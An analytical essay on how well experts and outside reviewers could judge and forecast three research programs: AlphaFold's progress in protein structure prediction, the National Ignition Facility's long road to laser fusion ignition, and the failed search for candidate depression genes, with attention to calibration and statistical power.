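DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, entered CASP for the first time in 2018 and won with AlphaFold. On the hardest proteins, the best scores rose from around 40 to over 60. Several groups had improved by then, and AlphaFold had the best prediction for only about a third of the targets. Most other groups predicted only whether two amino acids touched. AlphaFold's main new idea was to predict the probability of each possible distance between them, and then to look for the shape that best fitted these predictions. The researcher Jinbo Xu had published a method for predicting distances a few weeks before the results came out.

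AlQuraishi described the result as about two rounds' worth of progress in one. He wrote that if the trend continued, the problem might count as solved in perhaps four years, at least for a protein's overall shape. He added that there was no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new ideas, and that people might have left the conference a bit too optimistic.

Two years later AlphaFold2 had a median GDT of 92.4. For the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the next best predictions were below 60. The report on that round, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), rated the predictions for about two thirds of the targets as competitive with experiment.

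DeepMind had rebuilt the method for AlphaFold2. Earlier programs reduced the related sequences to statistics about pairs of positions, predicted contacts or distances from these, and passed the predictions to a separate program that built the shape. Distances predicted this way can contradict each other, as when A is predicted to be 5 ångströms from B, B 5 from C, and A 20 from C. AlphaFold2 kept the full set of sequences and processed it repeatedly, each time using its latest predicted shape to determine which sequences to weight most heavily. DeepMind also trained the whole system together to predict the final shape, whereas earlier teams had trained theirs to predict a proxy, such as the contacts.

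The scores were so high that the assessors were suspicious. Nick Grishin, one of them, said at a meeting that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow." To check, Lupas's group asked the anonymous group to predict the structure of a membrane protein that nobody had solved, so there was no answer to copy. Lupas's group had X-ray data from the protein, but for almost ten years they had been unable to determine its structure from the data, because X-ray measurements leave out information that a good enough model can supply. With AlphaFold2's models, they solved the structure easily.

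Hardly anyone seems to have forecast a jump of this size. Lupas and colleagues write that no one was prepared for it. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi corrected people who credited him with predicting it. He had not expected scores above 90 for most targets until the late 2020s, and might have said they were impossible without physics-based simulation. CASP's organizers had also thought physics would be essential for getting the last details right, which is why they added a category for polishing rough predictions in 2008. After 2020 they concluded that they had probably been wrong.

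I would not blame AlQuraishi much for this forecast, since he extended the trend he could see and said what might break it. But it shows how little knowing the field well helped with the timing. The funder of 2010 could have learned from experts which ingredients mattered, but would still have had no reliable date.

### What AlphaFold2 solved

Moult declared the problem solved for single protein chains in 2020, and most people at the conference seem to have agreed. The claim applies to proteins that fold into one stable shape and have relatives in the databases. It excludes proteins that switch between shapes, for example, and at that time it also excluded complexes, in which several proteins fit together.

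It also leaves out how a protein folds, the question that gave the field its name. AlphaFold2 predicts a chain's final shape but not the steps by which the chain reaches it. Nor can anyone easily extract a theory from the network. Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that it wasn't clear what the 2018 systems had learned about how proteins are built, and that it might never be possible to say in a meaningful way.

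People disagree about how much this matters. Lupas and colleagues consider the objection that a real solution would require understanding to be a matter of semantics. AlQuraishi thinks that predicting the final shape and explaining the folding process are different problems, and that the second might take 5 years or 100. His view is more useful to a funder because it focuses on what the funder paid for instead of what counts as "solved". In 2020, a funder who needed shapes to design drugs got most of what they wanted, while one who wanted to find out how proteins fold was still waiting. A research program can reach its technical goal without answering the scientific question behind it, so an outside judge should find out early which of the two the program has promised.

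Without an explanation, users need another way to know when to trust a prediction. AlphaFold2 estimates the accuracy of each part of the shape it predicts, and CASP also tests such estimates. In 2024 the organizers gave teams about 8,000 candidate shapes for each of many proteins and asked them to pick the best. Picking by AlphaFold2's own estimates worked better than any outside method.

### Where progress has slowed again

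AlQuraishi predicted in 2020 that most of the remaining cases, including protein complexes, had become engineering problems, which were perhaps hard but had a known path to a solution. He was less sure about proteins that take several shapes. He was largely right about complexes. Predictions of their structures became far more accurate in 2022, once teams had adapted AlphaFold's methods.

The 2024 round was more disappointing. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025), Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues write that things "seem to have stalled." For single proteins this is good news, since the predictions are about as close to the experiments as the experiments' own errors allow. Elsewhere there was plenty of room left:

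- **Complexes** improved only slightly. Antibodies attached to their targets remained difficult, probably because the two sides didn't evolve together and so their sequences contain no correlated changes to exploit. DeepMind's newer AlphaFold3 did a little better than AlphaFold2 on complexes, but Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, found that the difference disappeared when teams ran AlphaFold2 many more times and chose among the results.
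- **RNA**, a chain molecule related to DNA, also folds into shapes. Almost all predictions were poor unless a related shape was already known, and deep learning did no better than older methods.
- **Drug binding** gave mixed results. On test sets from two drug companies, AlphaFold3 placed about half of the drug-like molecules accurately enough to be useful to a chemist. Predictions of how strongly each molecule binds were much worse.

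The organizers scored the binding-strength predictions with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The predictions reached 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means they would put two randomly chosen molecules in the right order about 71% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The organizers then gave the teams the true shapes of the complexes and let them try again, but the predictions got no better. A lack of accurate shapes was therefore not what limited these predictions, and a funder who had treated accurate shapes as a proxy for finding drugs would have been misled.

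The organizers think RNA structure is harder to predict than protein structure mainly because there are too few examples, though chemistry may also play a part. In 2024 the public archive released just 116 structures containing only RNA. If the organizers are right, the success with proteins depended on a stock of data that many neighboring problems lack, and that success alone is not a reason to expect the same methods to work on those problems.

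For the 2026 round, CASP (2026) shifted its focus to categories where deep learning was still failing, including RNA, immune complexes and drug binding. The first results came out at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) reported in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, published by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The report gives the team's rankings but no accuracy scores. Some team comes first in every round, including those during the plateau, so readers would need the scores to tell whether the field is making progress again.

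## Laser fusion at the National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California is the world's largest laser. The US government spent about $3.5 billion on it, mainly to study the physics of nuclear weapons without exploding any. Researchers were supposed to ignite a capsule of fusion fuel there by September 2012, but didn't manage it until December 2022. Outside experts reviewed the project many times along the way and often commented on its chances, so we know what they thought before anyone knew the outcome.

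### How a shot works

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. NIF's fuel is deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only at temperatures of tens of millions of degrees. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2010), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, and Grace (2026), in *Inertial Fusion Energy*, a lecture by a Livermore physicist, explain how NIF reaches them:

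1. The laser's 192 beams enter a hollow metal cylinder about a centimeter long, called a hohlraum, through holes at both ends and heat its gold-lined wall.
2. The wall gives off X-rays. These heat the surface of a capsule about two millimeters wide in the middle of the cylinder, which has a layer of frozen fuel inside it.
3. The surface blows off, and the recoil drives the rest of the capsule inward, as exhaust drives a rocket.
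4. Within a few billionths of a second the fuel collapses, and a hot spot at its center begins to fuse.
5. Fusion produces fast helium nuclei, called alpha particles, which heat the fuel around them so that it fuses too. This self-heating has to spread before the fuel flies apart, about a tenth of a billionth of a second later.

The original plan was to shrink the capsule's radius by a factor of about 35. Volume changes with the cube of the radius, so this would squeeze the capsule to about 1/43,000 of its original volume. Grace compares it to crushing a basketball to the size of a pea while keeping it round. If one side moves in faster than the other, or if capsule material mixes into the fuel and cools it, the reaction dies out.

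The usual measure of success is the target gain:

$$G = \frac{\text{fusion energy released}}{\text{laser energy delivered to the target}}$$

Ignition means a gain above 1. A National Academies committee adopted this definition in 1997, before construction started, which later made it hard to dispute whether NIF had succeeded.

### "Likely, but not guaranteed"

Livermore's forecasts were poor. According to NRDC's *Background on the National Ignition Facility (NIF) Project*, the Livermore physicist John Nuckolls predicted in 1972 that one kilojoule of laser energy would be enough for ignition. When that failed, the weapons laboratories raised the figure to 5, 10, 100 and 200 kilojoules, and finally to 1.8 megajoules, 1,800 times the first estimate. NRDC, an environmental group, had sued over NIF and so had reason to present the record unfavorably, but an outside judge could have checked these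 forecasts without knowing any physics.

In 1995 Stephen Bodner, who ran the laser fusion program at the US Naval Research Laboratory, published a paper against the design. According to Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits* (2016), he predicted that the intense light would create instabilities in the plasma, the hot electrically charged gas inside the hohlraum. These instabilities and unpredictable magnetic fields would prevent the capsule from imploding evenly enough to ignite. Bodner had worked at Livermore for ten years and understood the method. He also favored a rival one, in which a different type of laser shines directly on the capsule.

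The National Academies' committee reviewed the plans two years later. It found no "show stoppers" and called ignition "likely, but not guaranteed." But it also found problems in the preparatory experiments on Livermore's previous laser, Nova, for which the government had set twelve goals. After designers decided to fill the hohlraum with gas, the experiments no longer met several of the goals and barely met others. In one series, capsules were supposed to shrink to a twentieth of their original radius but only shrank to a tenth. The committee concluded that Nova could not reach that goal and that the goal wasn't worth a delay. It also noted that nobody could yet simulate a whole ignition target in three dimensions.

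NIF would deliver at least 60 times as much energy as Nova did in routine use, so the committee was extrapolating a long way. The committee also gave no date, so its forecast could hardly turn out wrong.

### Two reviews of the first deadline

JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, was asked whether NIF would ignite a target by 2010. In its report, *NIF Ignition*, Hammer, Bildsten and colleagues (2005) wrote that success in the early attempts, "while possible, is unlikely." Livermore planned to start with only 1 MJ of laser energy, and at that level small changes in a few calculated quantities would prevent ignition. The group, whose consultants included Bodner, found nothing that ruled out ignition, but thought nobody could say how many experiments it would take. This assessment was careful because it separated the chance of meeting the deadline from the chance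 of ever succeeding.

JASON also recommended a standing committee of outside experts. GAO found in 2010 that Livermore had taken four years to set one up, that the committee reported to Livermore's own director, and that it mostly reviewed work after it was done. The cost of the ignition campaign had risen from $1.6 billion to over $2 billion, and its end date had been pushed back a year to September 2012.

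Independent experts told GAO that ignition on the first attempt, planned for late 2010, was still unlikely. Their agreement with the 2005 review added little independent evidence, because five of the experts GAO interviewed were members of JASON and others came from Bodner's old laser program.

### When experiments and simulations disagree

NIF's designers used computer simulations to choose their targets, and the targets ignited in those simulations. The first experiments therefore also tested the simulations.

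Bodner went to a physics conference in November 2010 to hear the early results. His report for NRDC, *An Assessment of the National Ignition Facility* (2010), describes Livermore's discovery that its simulations had left out a standard piece of atomic physics, one of the ways charged atoms in a plasma recapture electrons. His own laboratory had included it since the early 1990s. When Livermore's scientists added it and made some other corrections, the calculated temperature of the plasma in the hohlraum fell by about 40%. A cooler plasma reflects more of the laser light, and the X-rays had been heating the capsule unevenly, which helped explain why the first capsules had collapsed into pancake shapes.

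When Bodner asked why the effect had been left out, he was told that including it would have taken too much computing. He replied, reasonably, that the designers should then have been less confident before the government built the laser. Someone with no training in plasma physics could have understood this exchange. Other laboratories had included the effect, which also suggests that Livermore had not asked enough outsiders to check its work.

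A year later Steven Koonin, the Energy Department's undersecretary for science, completed the fourth in a series of short reviews. Physics Today's *NIF ignition milestone remains elusive with 10 months to go* (2011) reported that the best shots produced only 20% of the fusion energy simulations predicted, even after the scientists had adjusted the simulations to fit earlier results. Koonin suggested that the program start thinking about a "Plan B."

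### The evidence in May 2012

Ten outside reviewers met on May 31, 2012, four months before the deadline. *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012), the government's summary of their views, includes the numbers below.

| Quantity | Goal or assumption | Result by May 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignition threshold factor | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Implosion speed | 370 km/s | Fusion yield dropped above 300 km/s |
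| Capsule shell left when mixing becomes a problem | 0.28 mg | 0.40 mg |
| Fuel mass per unit of area after compression | 100% of requirement | 85% |
| Pressure at the center | 100% of requirement | 33–50% |

The ignition threshold factor was a proxy that combined a shot's neutron count with a measure of how tightly the fuel was packed. A target that released 1 MJ would score 1.0, and clear signs of self-heating would appear at about 0.3 to 0.5. The factor had also been 0.1 the previous November, so an outside judge who had recorded it then would have known that about half a year of work on a better-controlled laser had not changed it.

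The implosion speed explains much of the problem. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a shell at 300 km/s carries about a third less energy than the same shell at 370 km/s. The designers had expected to reach higher speeds by burning off more of the shell. But a thinner shell is less stable, and capsule material began to mix into the fuel when more of the shell remained than they had assumed. Beyond that point, which the reviewers called a "mix cliff," trying to drive the shell faster made the result worse. Some reviewers wondered whether NIF had enough energy to achieve ignition at all.

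The reviewers praised the laser, the targets and the measurements. They thought the most important problem was the gap between simulations and experiments, because the program could fire only a limited number of shots and needed simulations to choose them. The good measurements made this diagnosis more believable. If the laser had been unreliable, the scientists could have blamed it for every bad result.

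The deadline was less informative. *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012*, the program's own account, explains that NIF lacked almost all the necessary instruments when construction ended in 2009, and that installing and testing equipment took about half of the next three years. The researchers therefore had much less than three years for experiments.

### Odds in words

The government asked each reviewer for the probability of ignition by the end of December 2012. Crandall's summary contains none of these numbers. It calls the chance "extremely low" in one place and ignition "highly unlikely" in another, and adds that several reviewers were optimistic about ignition "within a few years."

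One reader may take the reviewers' "extremely low" chance of ignition to mean 1% and another 10%. The difference matters to a funder deciding whether to pay for six more months of attempts. The phrase also can't be scored afterwards to check the reviewers' calibration, whereas a numerical forecast can. NIF did not achieve ignition in 2012, so a forecast of 1% would have a Brier score of 0.0001 and a forecast of 10% would have a score of 0.01.

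The optimists' forecast is even harder to use. Nobody outside the review knows how many optimists there were, how confident they were or what they meant by "a few years". If one of them had given a 70% chance by the end of 2016, the next panel could have seen that this person had been too hopeful and given their later opinions less weight. The government had collected at least some of the information needed for such a record, but the version it published was useless for that purpose.

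### "If" and not "when"

NIF missed its deadline. In December 2012 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that pays for NIF, told Congress it had no compelling evidence that the approach could not work, but said it was too early to say whether it would.

By May 2016 the NNSA sounded more doubtful. It wrote that the question was whether, not when, NIF would be able to reach ignition in its "current configuration." Its reviewers knew of no design that would guarantee ignition, and said that the simulations did not capture the physics needed for confident predictions. The new goal was to determine by 2020 whether NIF could ignite a target.

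Bodner told Physics Today that this confirmed his 1995 prediction, and that it had taken the field 21 years and many billions of dollars to vindicate him. Much of what he had warned about was real. John Edwards, who led the fusion work at NIF, acknowledged instabilities in the hohlraum and said larger hohlraums might fix them, if the laser had enough energy. But the review hadn't concluded ignition was impossible. Experiments had also made some progress by then, showing self-heating in a laboratory for the first time.

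### What changed

In *Celebrating NIF Ignition*, a physicist who designed targets for NIF until 2019 and writes online as dhmunro gives a simple explanation for the long delay. Until 2016 the team kept trying to make something like the original capsule work. Its radius was supposed to shrink by a factor of 30 to 40, and it never performed as well as the simulations predicted. After 2016 the designers turned to capsules that shrink less, which looked worse in simulations but left more room for error. The one that finally ignited shrank by a factor of about 20.

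The capsules also got better. Their makers, who had switched from plastic to diamond, reduced pits and voids about a hundredfold between 2018 and 2021. They also narrowed the capsule's fuel-filling tube from 10 thousandths of a millimeter to 2, because even the tube disturbed the implosion. More instruments let researchers see how each shot had gone wrong. AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026), which summarizes a review by NIF's scientists, also credits better models and detailed three-dimensional simulations. The scientists had many more measurements to check these simulations against than before.

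Yields rose slowly at first. Each fusion reaction produces one neutron and about 2.8 × 10⁻¹² joules, so the record of 6 × 10¹⁴ neutrons in September 2011 corresponds to about 1.7 kilojoules. *NIF achieves record double fusion yield* (2018) reports a new record of 54 kilojoules, which was only about 3% of the energy the laser could deliver.

From these two numbers, an outsider could have projected that the yield would reach 2 MJ in about 250 more years if it kept rising by the same amount each year, or around 2025 if it kept doubling at the same rate. Two points are weak evidence for either curve, but self-heating was a reason to take the doubling more seriously. Once alpha particles begin to heat the fuel, a slightly better implosion produces more fusion, which heats the fuel further.

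In August 2021 a shot produced 1.37 MJ, about eight times the previous record, from 1.97 MJ of laser light. According to *National Ignition Facility's laser-fusion milestone ignites debate* (Cartlidge, 2022), the team achieved this by making the hohlraum's entrance holes smaller and lowering the laser's peak power, so that more of the X-ray energy arrived late in the shot. Omar Hurricane, Livermore's chief fusion scientist, said that this already counted as ignition because self-heating had outpaced the loss of heat, although the shot fell short of the 1997 definition.

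The team then tried to repeat the shot, but the yields ranged from less than a fifth to about half of the original. Tiny flaws in the capsules were the main suspected cause. The lower yields might have discouraged a funder, but they also suggested what to fix. The designers made the capsules thicker, so that flaws did less damage, and raised the laser energy to 2.05 MJ to drive the extra weight. The 2012 team had already planned to try thicker capsules and a stronger laser pulse. On December 5, 2022, NIF produced 3.15 MJ, a gain of about 1.5.

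| Year | Highest yield in the sources | Target gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.0017 MJ | Under 0.01 |
| 2018 | 0.054 MJ | Under 0.1 |
| 2020 | 0.1 MJ | Under 0.1 |
| 2021 | 1.37 MJ | 0.7 |
| 2022 | 3.15 MJ | 1.5 |
| 2023 | 3.88 MJ | 1.9 |
| 2024 | 5.2 MJ | 2.4 |
| 2025 | 8.6 MJ | 4.1 |

The 2025 record came from the second try of a design that had produced 5.0 MJ six weeks earlier. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) attributes the higher yield to a better target and better delivery of the laser light. So results still vary a lot from shot to shot, even though ignition has become repeatable.

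In March 2026 the record fusion yield was still 8.6 MJ (Evangelista, 2026, *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities*). Debris had damaged the laser's optics, and Livermore had temporarily limited the laser to 1.9 MJ. Brunton (2026, *National Ignition Facility Update*) expects an upgrade to 2.6 MJ of laser energy to begin operating in 2032, if it is funded. He expects it to produce yields above 30 MJ, more than three times the record, with 25% more laser energy than the record shot used. Given how earlier forecasts for NIF turned out, it would be worth asking the upgrade's reviewers how likely it is to reach that yield and publishing the probability they give.

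### How good the reviewers were

Three groups of outside reviewers, JASON, GAO's experts and the 2012 panel, each correctly expected the program to miss its next deadline. They were also right to distrust the simulations. They could make these judgments without knowing whether ignition was possible, by noticing that the plan left little room for error and, by 2012, that the results were far from the goal.

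Longer-term predictions were less accurate. The optimists of 2012 expected ignition within a few years, but it took more than ten. The NNSA's reviewers were too doubtful in 2016, since ignition came six and a half years later. They never gave a probability, and a single outcome couldn't have shown that one was wrong. But they had better evidence against the existing designs and simulations than against the laser. If a simulation is too unreliable to show that a target will ignite, its failures are also weak evidence about whether some other target could.

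The extra laser energy doesn't fully justify the 2016 doubts about the machine's "current configuration" either. IFPiLM's *Igniting the future* reports that a shot in October 2023 produced 2.4 MJ using 1.9 MJ of laser energy, just above the original design energy of 1.8 MJ.

Experts who had seen the 2021 result made better predictions but were still too cautious. In 2022 Michael Campbell of the University of Rochester told Cartlidge that NIF could reach a gain of 1 "over the next 2–5 years." NIF did so later that year.

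A critic can correctly explain why a program is failing but wrongly conclude that it can't recover. Bodner identified problems that Livermore had underestimated, and he rightly asked why its simulations had left out standard physics, but he mistakenly treated the problems as insurmountable. By the time NIF succeeded, the yield was limited mainly by flaws in the capsules, which the manufacturers could reduce. NRDC's calculations were also too pessimistic. It had deduced from fragments of information about secret underground tests that ignition might take a laser pulse of 100 MJ, about 50 times what NIF needed.

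### Ignition is not a power plant

The definition of ignition counts only the laser light that reaches the target as input. By Grace's figures, the December 2022 shot used 322 MJ of electricity to produce 3.15 MJ of fusion energy, about 1% as much. NIF's designers had wanted the cheapest laser that would work, and a more efficient one would help. But Campbell estimates that a commercial plant needs a gain of 50 to 100, and doesn't expect such plants before the middle of the century.

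The plant in Grace's lecture would also fire 15 times a second, while NIF fires at most a few times a day. The plant would need more than a million precise, frozen targets every day, and it would have to turn the energy into electricity and produce its own tritium. Grace thinks the benefits justify the effort. According to the forum page *Stephen E. Bodner*, Bodner has argued since ignition that NIF's results are useless for fusion power because its method can't reach high enough gains.

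This claim is different from the one he made in 1995, and ignition doesn't refute it. The change that got NIF to ignition may make a power plant harder to build. The original capsule would have burned about a third of its fuel, while the capsule that ignited in 2022 shrank less, reached a lower density and burned only about 4%. According to dhmunro, a power plant would need the stronger compression that has so far failed.

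## The search for depression genes

Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for about 37% of the variation in people's risk of depression. From the early 1990s, researchers looked for the genes responsible, and most tested only a few likely ones. They published thousands of analyses, many of them positive, but almost all the positive results now appear to be false. Outsiders could tell from NIF's publicly missed targets that it was in trouble, but depression genetics was harder to judge because the published results looked like success.

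### Picking a gene for a reason

Many genes come in slightly different versions, called variants. In a candidate-gene study, researchers choose a gene because of what it does in the body, find out which variants each participant carries, and check whether depression is more common among people with one variant than among those with another.

The most popular candidate was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that carries the chemical messenger serotonin back into brain cells. Common antidepressants block this protein, so it was reasonable to suspect the gene. A stretch of DNA beside the gene, called 5-HTTLPR, has a short and a long variant, and the short one makes the gene less active. Everyone inherits two copies, one from each parent.

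Early studies disagreed about whether people with the short variant were more often depressed. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi, Terrie Moffitt and colleagues suggested in *Science* that the variant might matter only under stress. Some evidence from animals supported this. For example, mice without a working transporter gene were more fearful than other mice when stressed, but no different otherwise.

The team tested the idea on 847 people from Dunedin, New Zealand, whom researchers had followed since early childhood. At 26, the participants told interviewers about stressful events since their 21st birthday, such as money or housing trouble, and about any depression in the past year. Among participants with four or more stressful events, 33% of those with at least one short copy had been depressed, compared with 17% of those with two long copies. The gene had no significant effect on its own.

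The study was careful in several ways. The team collected reports from someone who knew each participant well, and these showed the same pattern. They checked that stress after age 21 did not "predict" depression before that age, and they wrote that discussing clinical uses would be premature until others had replicated the result.

But in the most striking comparison, only 29 participants had two long copies and four or more stressful events, so the 17% was about 5 people. If another 5 had been depressed, the difference would have disappeared. The statistical test used all the participants, but its result was not strong either. For diagnosed depression, chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about 6% of the time (p = 0.056), and researchers usually require less than 5%. The results for symptoms met that standard, at 2%.

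The paper became one of the most influential in psychiatric genetics, with more than 8,000 citations by 2018. Other teams tested whether the same variant affected the risk of depression after hurricanes, bullying, strokes and hip fractures. *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a review written in 2013, counted almost 200 genes that researchers had tested for a link with depression.

### Why small studies could not find the real genes

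The program was based on the idea that a single common variant could have a large effect, at least in the right circumstances. Caspi and colleagues speculated that some disorders might come from a few genes whose effects depend on the environment, rather than from many genes with small effects. If that had been true, a few hundred participants could have been enough to detect the effects.

The real variants have tiny effects. Suppose one of them explains 0.1% of the variation in depression. Its correlation $r$ with depression is then $\sqrt{0.001}$, or about 0.032. In a study of $N$ people, chance moves the measured correlation up or down by a typical amount of $1/\sqrt{N}$, called the standard error. A result is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the study to have an 80% chance of getting such a result, the true correlation must be another 0.84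 standard errors beyond that line:

$$r\sqrt{N} = 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, \quad \text{so} \quad N = \frac{2.80^2}{r^2} = \frac{7.84}{0.001} = 7{,}840$$

A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. In 2011, Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller reviewed 103 studies of interactions between candidate genes and environments and found a median sample of 345 people. A study of that size has about 9% power to detect this variant's effect. Testing whether a gene's effect depends on stress usually takes even larger samples than testing the gene alone.

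Even 0.1% is too high an estimate. The strongest single variant known in 2018 had such a weak effect that a study would need about 34,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A study of 345 people would get a significant result for that variant about 6% of the time, barely more than the 5% it would get for a variant with no effect. About a fifth of the significant results for the real variant would point in the wrong direction.

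Small studies also exaggerate effects. With 345 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.106 to be significant, more than three times the true 0.032. Any study of that size that detects the variant's effect must therefore overstate it at least threefold, and larger studies will report a smaller effect. *The Genetics of Major Depression* lists several analyses that pooled earlier studies of the serotonin variant's direct effect. The variant raised the odds of depression by 20% in one analysis with about 1,000 people, and by 5% to 11% in four others with about 3,000 to 22,000 people.

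### How many positive findings were true

Low power doesn't only cause researchers to miss real effects. It also makes their positive findings less trustworthy. Let $p$ be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and let $\alpha$ be the chance that a false one produces a significant result, usually 5%. Then

$$\text{share of positive findings that are true} = \frac{\text{power} \times p}{\text{power} \times p + \alpha \times (1-p)}$$

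If 50 of 1,000 hypotheses about genes were true, researchers whose studies had 9% power would detect 4 or 5 of them. They would also get about 48 false positives from the other 950, so only about 9% of their positive findings would be true. The table shows how this percentage changes with better studies or better guesses.

| Share of hypotheses that are true | Positive findings that are true, at 9% power | At 80% power |
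|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 14% |
| 5% | 9% | 46% |
| 50% | 64% | 94% |

Someone who thinks biologists can pick the right gene half the time has some reason to believe the small studies. Most disagreement about the program can be understood as disagreement about which row applies.

The calculation also assumes that each team runs one test and publishes the result either way. A team that tests ten independent versions of a false hypothesis, such as in men, in women and with different definitions of stress, has a 40% chance of getting at least one significant result.

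### What an outsider could have seen by 2009

Duncan and Keller's review covered papers published from 2000 to 2009, so an outside judge could have made the same counts at the end of that decade. Results were significant in 96% of first reports but in 27% of replication attempts.

The 96% success rate among first reports should have been a warning, because with 9% power, fewer than one in ten would succeed even if every hypothesis were true. Either the effects were much larger than 0.1%, or researchers were mostly publishing the analyses that worked. Large effects should have been easy to replicate, and these weren't. The 27% success rate among replications is well above the 5% expected by chance, which on its own might suggest that some of the findings were real. But the failed replications had larger samples than the successful ones, and real effects would produce the opposite pattern.

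A stronger test of the serotonin finding came in June 2009. NIH, the US medical research agency, reported that a group led by Kathleen Merikangas had combined 14 studies with 14,250 participants. For 10 of the studies, the group obtained the original data, some of it unpublished, and analyzed it with the definitions used in 2003. People with more stressful events were clearly more likely to be depressed. According to NIMH's *Much Touted Depression Risk Gene May Not Add to Risk After All*, the gene made no difference, alone or combined with stress.

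The geneticist Neil Risch, who worked on the analysis, also gave a general reason for doubt that an outsider could follow without knowing anything about serotonin. He said in UCSF's *Depression Gene Risk Doubted* (2009) that the more causes a behavior has, the less likely any one of them is to stand out.

Caspi, Moffitt and others defended the hypothesis in a 2010 review, and its tables are useful even to someone who rejects their conclusion. One lists 24 studies of stressful life events, up to summer 2009. Sixteen, including the original, supported the hypothesis, and eight did not. The median sample was 531 people in the supporting studies and 1,256 in the others. None of the three largest studies supported the hypothesis.

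The sixteen supporting studies also reported different effects. In three, one short copy was enough to increase the effect of stress. In five, it took two copies, and in seven, each copy increased it. Four studies found the effect only in part of their data: two only in female participants, one only for abuse, and one only for events in the past five years.

The hypothesis had become more conditional over time. At first the short variant was supposed to raise the risk of depression. When the evidence was inconsistent, it was supposed to do so only under stress, and later only under certain kinds of stress or in certain people. After Duncan and Keller's review, a letter titled *Conceptual Issues in Psychiatric Gene-Environment Interaction Research* objected that they had missed the newer idea that supposed risk variants often act as "plasticity" variants, which make people more responsive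 to their surroundings in general. Under this idea, a variant can be harmful in one study and helpful in another.

Adding a condition can be a reasonable response to conflicting results if it leads to a new test, as the 2003 proposal did. But after larger samples failed to confirm that proposal, researchers added further conditions, many of which came from patterns they had noticed in existing data. This is typical of what Lakatos called a degenerating program.

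### What the defenders said

The 2010 review's main reply was that the failed replications had measured stress badly. People who fill in a checklist may forget serious events, include trivial ones, or blame their depression on something that happened to come before it. An interviewer can ask follow-up questions and establish when events happened. Large studies often used checklists to save money, so weighting studies by sample size gave more weight to poor measurements.

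The tables gave this reply some support. All nine life-event studies that used interviews supported the hypothesis, compared with seven of the fifteen that used questionnaires. Of twenty studies of specific stressors, such as child abuse or a stroke, eighteen were positive.

The nine interview studies succeeded more often than studies of their size should. Their median was 572 participants, which gives about 12% power to detect a variant that explains 0.1% of the variation. All nine would plausibly succeed only if the effect were very large, and an effect that large should still have been visible in samples of several thousand with cruder measurements. One of the positive studies of specific stressors had only 23 participants, all recovering from hip fractures. Selective publication explains this record more easily than good interviewing does.

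The defenders also argued that statistical replication was the wrong standard. Studies of brain scans, monkeys and genetically altered mice all seemed to connect the transporter gene with sensitivity to stress, and the defenders said this made the hypothesis far more plausible than a random guess, which would put it in the bottom row of the table above. But many of the brain-scan studies also had samples that were too small, and disabling a gene completely in mice reveals little about the effect of a common variant that only makes it somewhat less active.

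An outside judge in 2010 could not have ruled out the complaint about measurement, but it was testable. If it was right, a large study with good interviews should have found the effect. A funder could have asked the defenders how large an effect they expected such a study to find and what result would change their minds.

### Eighteen genes in very large samples

In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues, including Keller, tested the 18 genes that researchers had studied most often for depression. They used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people, many of them from the UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million volunteers. They published their main plan before starting, which made it harder to choose analyses based on their results.

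For 16 of the genes, most earlier studies had focused on one variant. The team tested each of these variants against up to eight measures of depression, both alone and in combination with childhood abuse, adult trauma, poverty and other hardships. They set a lenient standard for significance. Chance alone would produce, on average, about 0.4 significant direct effects and 1.6 significant combinations. They found one tiny direct effect and no significant combinations.

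The same data easily showed the effect of childhood trauma, which multiplied the odds of depression by about 1.66. If the short serotonin variant made trauma more harmful, the odds ratio for the interaction between them should also have been clearly above 1, but it was 0.99, well within the range of chance.

Border and colleagues also tried to answer the complaint about measurement by running simulations in which they replaced half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma reports with coin tosses. Their samples were so large that they would still almost certainly have detected effects big enough for candidate-gene studies to find. This accounts for random errors but doesn't fully rule out biased ones, such as depressed people remembering more bad events, which the defenders had warned about in 2010. But it is hard to think of a bias that would leave the effect of trauma so visible while almost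 completely hiding a large effect of the gene.

As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely related to depression than other genes. This may be the most damaging result, because it means the biological reasons for choosing them had not helped. The defenders' 50% row was therefore far too optimistic. Border and colleagues didn't blame the people who first chose the genes, which they called defensible targets given what anyone knew in the 1990s.

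Slate Star Codex's *5-HTTLPR* (2019) drew a stronger conclusion from the result, that almost any claim about a specific depression gene from a study of fewer than 34,000 people must be a false positive. This is about right for typical studies. If 5% of hypotheses are true, the formula implies that about 94% of positive findings from studies with 345 participants are false, even for a variant as strong as the best one then known. But the post's claim is too strict for a study of 20,000 people, which would have a better than even chance of detecting that variant.

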